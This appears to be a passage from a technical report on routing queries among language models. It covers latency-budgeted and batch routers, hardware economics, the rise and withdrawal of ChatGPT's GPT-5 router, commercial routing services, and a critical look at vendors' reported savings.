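Moslem and colleagues developed CRE-Router for organisations that run models on their own hardware. Like the clustering routers described earlier, it chooses one model for each cluster of queries, but applies the λ rule with measured running time in place of price. It sets λ so that the average time on training queries stays within a budget. A small classifier then checks the faster models' answers, and if it classifies an answer as wrong, the system sends the query to the strong model.

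The operator can set the budget as time per output token or per complete request, and this choice changes which models the router uses. The table shows results for 201 telecommunications mathematics problems, with up to 32 requests at once on each A100 chip.

| System | Accuracy | Time per token | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B, reasoning | 72.4% | 40.1 ms | 564 s |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 67.3% | 29.0 ms | 214 s |
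| Gemma4-26B, no reasoning | 66.3% | 26.3 ms | 36 s |
| CRE-Router, budget 25 ms per token | 67.4% | 21.5 ms | 194 s |
| CRE-Router, budget 25 s per request | 62.3% | 21.7 ms | 28 s |
| CRE-Router, budget 120 s per request | 69.6% | 23.4 ms | 131 s |
| FrugalGPT, per-token budget | 54.8% | 22.8 ms | 44 s |

The first two CRE-Router settings took almost the same time per token, but requests took seven times as long under the per-token budget. That budget favored models that generate tokens quickly, even if they reason at length. Under the per-request budget, the router sent three of the four clusters to Gemma4-26B without reasoning, a model it never selected under the per-token budget. Actual times slightly exceeded the 25-second budget because the test problems took longer than the training problems and the budget excludes escalations.

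The 120-second setting was about as accurate as Qwen3-30B and took 39% less time per request. But Gemma4-26B without reasoning took 36 seconds and was only about three points less accurate than that setting, a difference that could easily be due to chance on a test this small. Moslem and colleagues acknowledge that a single model may be preferable when it is accurate and cheap enough.

The comparison also favors the router because the router had more hardware. Each model in the pool occupies its own chip, so CRE-Router used two or three chips, while a single model used one. An operator with three chips could instead run three copies of Gemma4-26B and divide the requests among them. Each copy would handle fewer requests at once, so the model would respond considerably faster.

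New hardware can change the best choice of models too. Using two chips instead of one made models 1.0 to 1.7 times as fast per token, depending on the model. With the same budget, CRE-Router chose different models for one chip than for two on all three of the study's tests. On two of those tests, a budget that required a mixture of models on one chip was enough for the strong model to answer everything on two chips. An operator who changes the hardware has to measure running times again but can reuse the graded answers.

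These were real measurements, but the researchers ran each cluster of queries separately and combined the results. They did not test how the system performs under bursts of mixed traffic.

### When capacity dictates the split

As traffic approaches the pool's total capacity, the router has fewer options. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with three servers running an 8-billion-weight Llama model and one running a 1-billion-weight model. Each server with the larger model could handle 21.75 requests a second, and the server with the smaller model could handle 69.

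At 66 requests a second, the router could send anywhere from 1% to 100% of queries to the small model. At 119, the range narrowed to between 45% and 58%. If the router judged only 30% of queries easy enough for the small model, it would have to send some harder ones there too, or the queues at the large servers would keep growing.

When the large model can handle only a limited number of queries at a time, the router should send it the ones that gain most from it, just as it would with a limited budget. The router can compare these gains only if it considers several queries together.

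*Robust Batch-Level Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at LinkedIn for assigning queries to models in batches. For each batch, a program finds the assignment with the highest predicted average quality that stays within a cost budget and gives no model more queries than it can take. The calculation took 0.09 seconds for 50 queries and up to 0.4 seconds for 400. In live chat, both this calculation and the time needed to collect a batch add noticeably to the wait.

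When the researchers grouped queries at random, batch routing improved average quality by up to 4% over routing each query separately. When they put the most expensive queries in the same batches, the improvement was up to 24%. These tests had no capacity limits and required every batch to stay within the budget. The per-query router had to limit spending enough to keep the most expensive batch within budget, so it spent too little on the others. The benefit should be much smaller for a company that only needs to control its monthly bill.

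In a separate test with limits on both cost and hardware, the method matched the accuracy of the best single model, DeepSeek Chat, with 177 graphics processors instead of 800. Both numbers depend on the unrealistic assumption that each copy of a model handles one query at a time, so a batch of 100 queries would need 100 copies of DeepSeek Chat with eight processors each. Real servers handle dozens of queries at once, so neither number shows how many processors a company would have to buy. All of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' results come from simulations that used recorded answers rather than live traffic.

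### Rented tokens and owned machines

A customer who pays by the token saves money on every query that moves to a cheaper model. An organisation that owns its machines has already paid for the strong model, so it saves money only if routing frees capacity that it can use for something else or no longer has to provide. The same is largely true of a customer who reserves capacity from a provider, because the provider charges for that capacity whether or not the customer uses it.

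Suppose a server for the strong model costs $10 an hour and handles 10 queries a second. A company with a peak of 80 queries a second needs eight servers, which cost $80 an hour. A router moves half the queries to a cheap model, which needs one $10 server. The total cost falls to $50 an hour if the company can give up four of the strong model's servers, but rises to $90 if it has to keep all eight. A smaller company with a peak of 8 queries a second needs only one server for the strong model, and adding a cheap model would double its costs.

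List prices are also a poor measure of what a query costs on owned machines. In the example with 14 gigabytes of weights, adding a 28th request to a batch increases the data read in each round by only half a gigabyte, because the server reads the weights anyway. Aun and colleagues prove that no charge per request can at once match a server's costs exactly, add up across requests, and stay the same regardless of the server's other traffic.

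Routing can still save electricity on machines the organisation keeps. Patel, Chen and colleagues simulated a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips and found that routing could lower its power use by an average of 1.19 megawatts, or 16%, if either of two models could answer every query. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, this would save about $119 an hour, or just over a cent per chip.

An owner who applies the λ rule should therefore count the cost of extra electricity and extra waiting, but not the purchase price of machines already running. At night, when the strong model is nearly idle, that cost is close to zero, so even easy queries can go to the strong model. At peak times the congestion price rises, and it may be better to send these queries to the cheap model, provided it is not overloaded too.

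## Deployed systems: who routes and what they report saving

In August 2025 OpenAI placed a router between ChatGPT's users and its models. Over the next thirteen months it withdrew the router for most users, first on the free and low-cost plans and then for individual subscribers. Meanwhile, other companies began to sell routing to businesses and report large savings. Both cases show how routing fares in commercial use, but neither came with measurements like those from the experiments in earlier sections.

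### The router in ChatGPT

Before GPT-5, many ChatGPT users chose from a menu of models such as 4o, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 August 2025 describe GPT-5 as "a single auto-switching system". It combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. Paying users could still select the reasoning model themselves.

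According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose a model based on the conversation's type and complexity, whether the task needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data from real use: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model took over.

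Whether such a router saves money depends on what it replaces. Suppose a fast answer costs 1 unit, a reasoned answer costs 10, and the router sends a tenth of questions to the reasoning model. The average cost is then 1.9 units, which is 81% less than always reasoning and 90% more than never reasoning. ChatGPT's users pay a flat fee or nothing, so OpenAI covers this cost and users only have to wait for the answer.

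The backlash against GPT-5's launch is poor evidence of how often its router picked the wrong model, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, linked the anger to the router, but some users missed a particular model or its manner, and a perfect router would not have satisfied them. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, with no transition period. Willison (2025) records that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. On 12 August OpenAI restored it for all paying users and let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", though it still expected most to want Auto. Three days later it made GPT-5's tone warmer because users had found it too reserved.

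Users also complained that GPT-5 could take too long to answer, and in September 2025 OpenAI let subscribers choose how long it reasoned. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of the settings for GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. This is evidence from live use that waiting time matters to people, but it doesn't show that the faster answers were equally correct. The January update also accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting, meant for difficult questions, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February, 25 days later.

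### Why OpenAI withdrew it

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for users of the free plan and of Go, its cheapest subscription. Their questions now went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking themselves. OpenAI said the change was meant "to maximize choice". Gizmodo, which credits Wired with spotting the change, attributed it to cost in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The two explanations are compatible. Free users could already ask for reasoning, so they lost the reasoning they hadn't asked for, and OpenAI no longer had to pay for it. Removing a router can save money if the cheap model becomes the default.

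Subscribers kept automatic switching for longer. OpenAI moved the feature from the main menu to a settings page in March 2026 and retired it for Plus and Pro plans on 14 September. Its announcements give no figures for cost or accuracy, so they don't show whether the router failed to identify hard questions or identified them but cost too much.

Paying users now set the level of reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists four levels, from Instant to Extra High, that use the same model, and a separate Pro option that uses a stronger one. The levels available depend on the user's plan. Free and Go users get a version of Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model, and can press a "Think" button to make it reason for longer on harder questions. Most users therefore now choose how much effort one model applies, rather than choosing between models. The section on billing studies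 compared this option with routing.

Some models now also do part of the router's work themselves. OpenAI had planned from the start to combine the parts of GPT-5 into a single model, and by November 2025 GPT-5.1 Instant reasoned briefly on harder questions without switching to another model. GPT-6, introduced in ChatGPT in October 2026, can begin its answer while it is still reasoning and add to it later. This makes unnecessary reasoning less annoying for the user, but OpenAI still pays for it.

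Automatic switching survives in several places:

- In workspaces for companies, ChatGPT can still add reasoning while Instant is selected. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* explains that this may use up part of the customer's reasoning allowance and that a setting controls it.
- Administrators of larger organisations may have similar controls, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*.
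- A user of the $200 Pro plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves to GPT-5.6 at medium effort. This rule depends on past use, whatever the difficulty of the question.
- ChatGPT can still switch models for safety on every consumer plan where OpenAI has announced the end of routing for subscribers.

The safety rule originally sent conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 Instant handled them equally well, and began sending them to Instant because it could respond sooner. OpenAI could make this change because it had tested both models on this kind of conversation.

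### Routing as a service

Businesses can buy a router as a separate product, use one built into a cloud platform or write their own. Pan's *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠* ("When AI bills get out of control, model routers become companies' new way to cut costs"), a Chinese news article that draws partly on reporting by The Information, describes all three.

Customers of OpenRouter's automatic router, which uses technology from the routing company Not Diamond, set the balance between cost and quality on a scale from 0 to 10. The scale corresponds to λ in the theory section, but its settings have no obvious value in dollars, so a customer has to test several to find out how much each one costs and how much quality it loses. Companies can also set routers to favor cost, speed or performance, and can specify which models or providers they trust with their data (Mills, 2026, *Routing is coming for the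 frontier AI labs*). Such restrictions change the pool, so two customers of the same service may get quite different results.

About a third of the automatic router's choices go to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheap Google model, and only about a tenth to OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5. If every customer would otherwise have used GPT-5.5 for everything, the saving could be large, though never more than 90%. But people who choose an automatic router are probably watching their costs already, and many might have used a cheap model anyway. The shares also don't measure the quality of the answers. In Li and colleagues' test, OpenRouter's router scored lower than one inexpensive open model outside its pool.

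Databricks, which sells data and AI software to companies, offers routing through its Unity AI Gateway. It used the product internally before selling it. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, attributes the product's popularity to customers using up their budgets too fast. That is evidence of demand, but these customers may buy a router before anyone has measured how much it would save them.

Writing a simple router takes little work. Hunter Bown, who leads agent work at Arcee AI, gives DeepSeek V4 Flash a list of models and asks which one suits the prompt. Bown chose DeepSeek because it is cheap, but its cost depends on how long it reasons about the choice. Its successor, V4.1 Flash, was expensive in RealityBench because it reasoned at length. A routing model should therefore run with little or no reasoning, or its cost may cancel part of the saving.

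In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion, Mills reports. OpenRouter had raised $120 million in April, and by May it had 8 million users and offered 400 models. The purchase shows that access to many models through one service is valuable. It is weaker evidence that automatic routing is valuable, because OpenRouter's customers can choose the model themselves. Meta is reportedly developing a rival called Switchboard, which it may also use to reduce its own AI costs.

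OpenRouter's customers strongly favour cheap models. In August the platform's five most popular models were all open, OpenAI and Google had one model each in the top ten, and Anthropic had none. Mills adds that average token costs had fallen steeply since mid-May, as the leading laboratories cut prices to win back customers. If easy switching helped cause those cuts, it also benefited companies that do not use routing.

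### What the published savings consist of

Three companies' figures appear often in accounts of routing: a 97% cut in computing cost from Palantir, a 60% cut in tokens at McCarthy Building, and a 35% cut in cost from Cognition. The table adds an example from Palantir's documentation and lists separately the changes that contributed to each figure.

| Case | Reported result | What changed | Does software choose a model as work arrives? |
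|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir, one task | 97% lower computing cost | GPT-5.4 Nano replaced GPT-5.1 | no, one switch for the task |
| Palantir, documentation | 65% less computing per call | GPT-5.4 Mini replaced GPT-4o, and two prompts changed | no, one switch for the workflow |
| McCarthy Building | 60% fewer tokens than a year earlier | better-structured prompts, perhaps fewer repeated calls | not clear |
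| Cognition | 35% lower cost at an equal score | a cheap agent took over part of each task | yes, during each task |

The first three cases all involve Evolve, which helps a company find a better single model for a task. Palantir's *AIP Evolve* describes the process. A customer picks an existing workflow and a goal, such as lower cost. A group of AI agents then tries other models and prompts, tests the results and proposes a change for a person to review. Pan calls Evolve a routing tool, but once the person accepts the change, every call in the workflow goes to the new model.

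A saving of 97% would be almost impossible for a router that still used the strong model regularly. If all queries cost about the same, at most 3% could have stayed with GPT-5.1, even if GPT-5.4 Nano were free. Replacing a model outright easily produces savings of this size. In Switchcraft's test, GPT-5.4 Nano cost 92% less than GPT-5.4 and was 4.6 percentage points less accurate.

The case for such a switch therefore depends on whether the small model is good enough for the task. In Palantir's documentation, the original workflow used 204.6 compute-seconds per call and the new one 72.4. Both versions passed all ten test cases. But a system that fails on a quarter of its inputs would still pass ten random tests about one time in eighteen:

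0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056.

The example shows how to use the product, and a company could ask for far more test cases. But anyone who copied the example's settings could accept a serious loss of quality without noticing.

McCarthy's 60% is a fall in tokens, and moving work to a cheaper model doesn't by itself reduce token use, so most of the fall must have come from something else. Evolve also rewrites prompts to suit the chosen model and stops software from sending the same request twice. Pan attributes McCarthy's lower token use partly to better-structured prompts. The company's work may also have been different from a year earlier. A 60% fall in tokens also doesn't imply a 60% lower bill, as Weinberger and Hozez's experiment with coding agents showed.

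### Cognition's two agents

Devin Fusion, a version of Cognition's software-writing agent Devin, comes closest to the routing studied in laboratories. Cognition announced it on 29 June 2026. Kira (2026), in *Devin Fusion*, describes how a strong model leads the work while a cheap "sidekick" does the mechanical parts, and the system can change models mid-task. Cognition reported about 35% lower cost at the same quality, on a benchmark it built itself.

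ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* explains that the two agents work side by side, each with its own tools and gathering its own context, unlike a system that classifies each prompt and sends it to one model. This design probably also makes switching cheaper, because each model can keep its own conversation cached.

Cognition published newer figures in August, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It's Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) gives the average cost per task on FrontierCode, Cognition's test of whether a project could accept an agent's code.

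| System | Score | Cost per task | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 alone | 62.8 | $5.84 | – |
| Fable 5.1 alone | 63.6 | $2.68 | −54% |
| Devin Fusion | 63.2 | $1.43 | −47% |

Cognition reports that two models together cost 47% less than the strong one alone, with a score only 0.4 points lower. But switching from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would have saved a customer more: $3.16 a task, compared with a further $1.25 from Fusion. About $2.31 of the $3.16 came from Anthropic's lower price for rereading cached text, which fell from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens on the new model. A typical task reread about 3 million tokens.

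The same figures include a price reversal like those Chen, Zhang and colleagues found. Claude Opus 5 had half Fable 5.1's list price for output ($25 against $50 per million tokens) but cost more per task, at $3.51. It read 4.5 million tokens from its cache, 1.5 times as many as Fable 5.1, and each of those tokens cost twice as much.

Cognition expected Devin's users to save 10% to 25% on real work from the whole update, even though Fable 5.1 was 54% cheaper than Fable 5 on the benchmark. It doesn't explain the difference, but many customers had probably not been running Fable alone on every task. Savings from Fusion itself should also be smaller in practice than on the benchmark, since an organisation that already uses a cheaper model for simple work has less to gain.

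### The missing comparison group

Most company reports compare a bill before a change with a bill after it. This method credits the router with everything else that happened in between. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on models. During a year it removes repeated calls, which cuts the bill by 20%, and then shortens its prompts, which cuts the rest by 25%. Its provider halves all prices. The bill is now

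$100,000 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = $30,000.

If the company also installed a router that year, it could truthfully report that its bill had since fallen by 70%, even if the router had saved nothing. After the price cuts of 2026, almost any customer could have found a similarly impressive figure.

Publication makes the problem worse, because a seller chooses which customers to write about. If a router saves its 100 customers 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the savings follow a normal distribution, the most successful customer will save about 58%. An advertisement with that figure would be accurate, but a new customer should still expect to save about 20%. Palantir's 97% also comes from one case, and the figure doesn't show how typical that case was.

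Sellers also decide how to measure quality. Cognition has good reasons for building its own benchmark, FrontierCode, since code can pass tests and still be too untidy for a project to accept. The benchmark penalises an agent for changing files unrelated to the task, for example. But a company that designs both a product and its test may unintentionally tune one to the other, so other researchers need to repeat the comparison on different work.

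A live experiment would avoid most of these problems. The company would randomly assign a small share of its users, perhaps 5%, to a system without the router and run both systems over the same weeks, so that new prices, shorter prompts and better models would affect both groups equally. It could then compare the groups' cost per finished task, repeated questions, complaints and corrections by staff. It should assign whole users or conversations, since splitting a conversation between the two systems would disrupt its prompt cache and mix the systems' effects.

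If the router does save 35%, a test that keeps 5% of traffic on the strong model costs only 0.05 × 35%, or 1.75%, of the original bill. A small company might still need months to detect a modest loss of quality (see the section on tests of quality). OpenAI could have detected one far sooner, because ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025.

### Agreement and conflict with laboratory results

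Cognition's original 35% saving is close to what independent tests of other systems would suggest. Avengers-Pro saved about 32% in Li and colleagues' retest, and Switchcraft saved about half. Those systems chose a model for each question, while Fusion splits long tasks, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence. ARIA, which also pairs a strong model with a cheap one on software work, lowered costs but completed clearly fewer repairs than the strong model alone. Cognition's claim of equal quality is therefore more surprising than its cost claim, and most needs an outside test.

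According to Pan, the Japanese laboratory Sakana AI has a system that sends mathematics mainly to GPT-5.5 and science to Gemini, and the company says its overall accuracy matches that of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. Such specialisation also helps in independent tests, but it gained only about three points in Li and colleagues' flagship pool.

Shriyash Upadhyay, the founder of the routing company Martian, told the same reporters that routers with excellent benchmark scores don't always do as well in practice, and that even a sophisticated router has trouble predicting the best model from a user's first prompt. *The Routing Plateau* reached much the same conclusion from 21 methods. To address this, Martian studies the computations inside models as well as their answers, an approach similar to the probes described in the theory section. Cognition lets the work begin and changes models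 once the agents have more information about the task.
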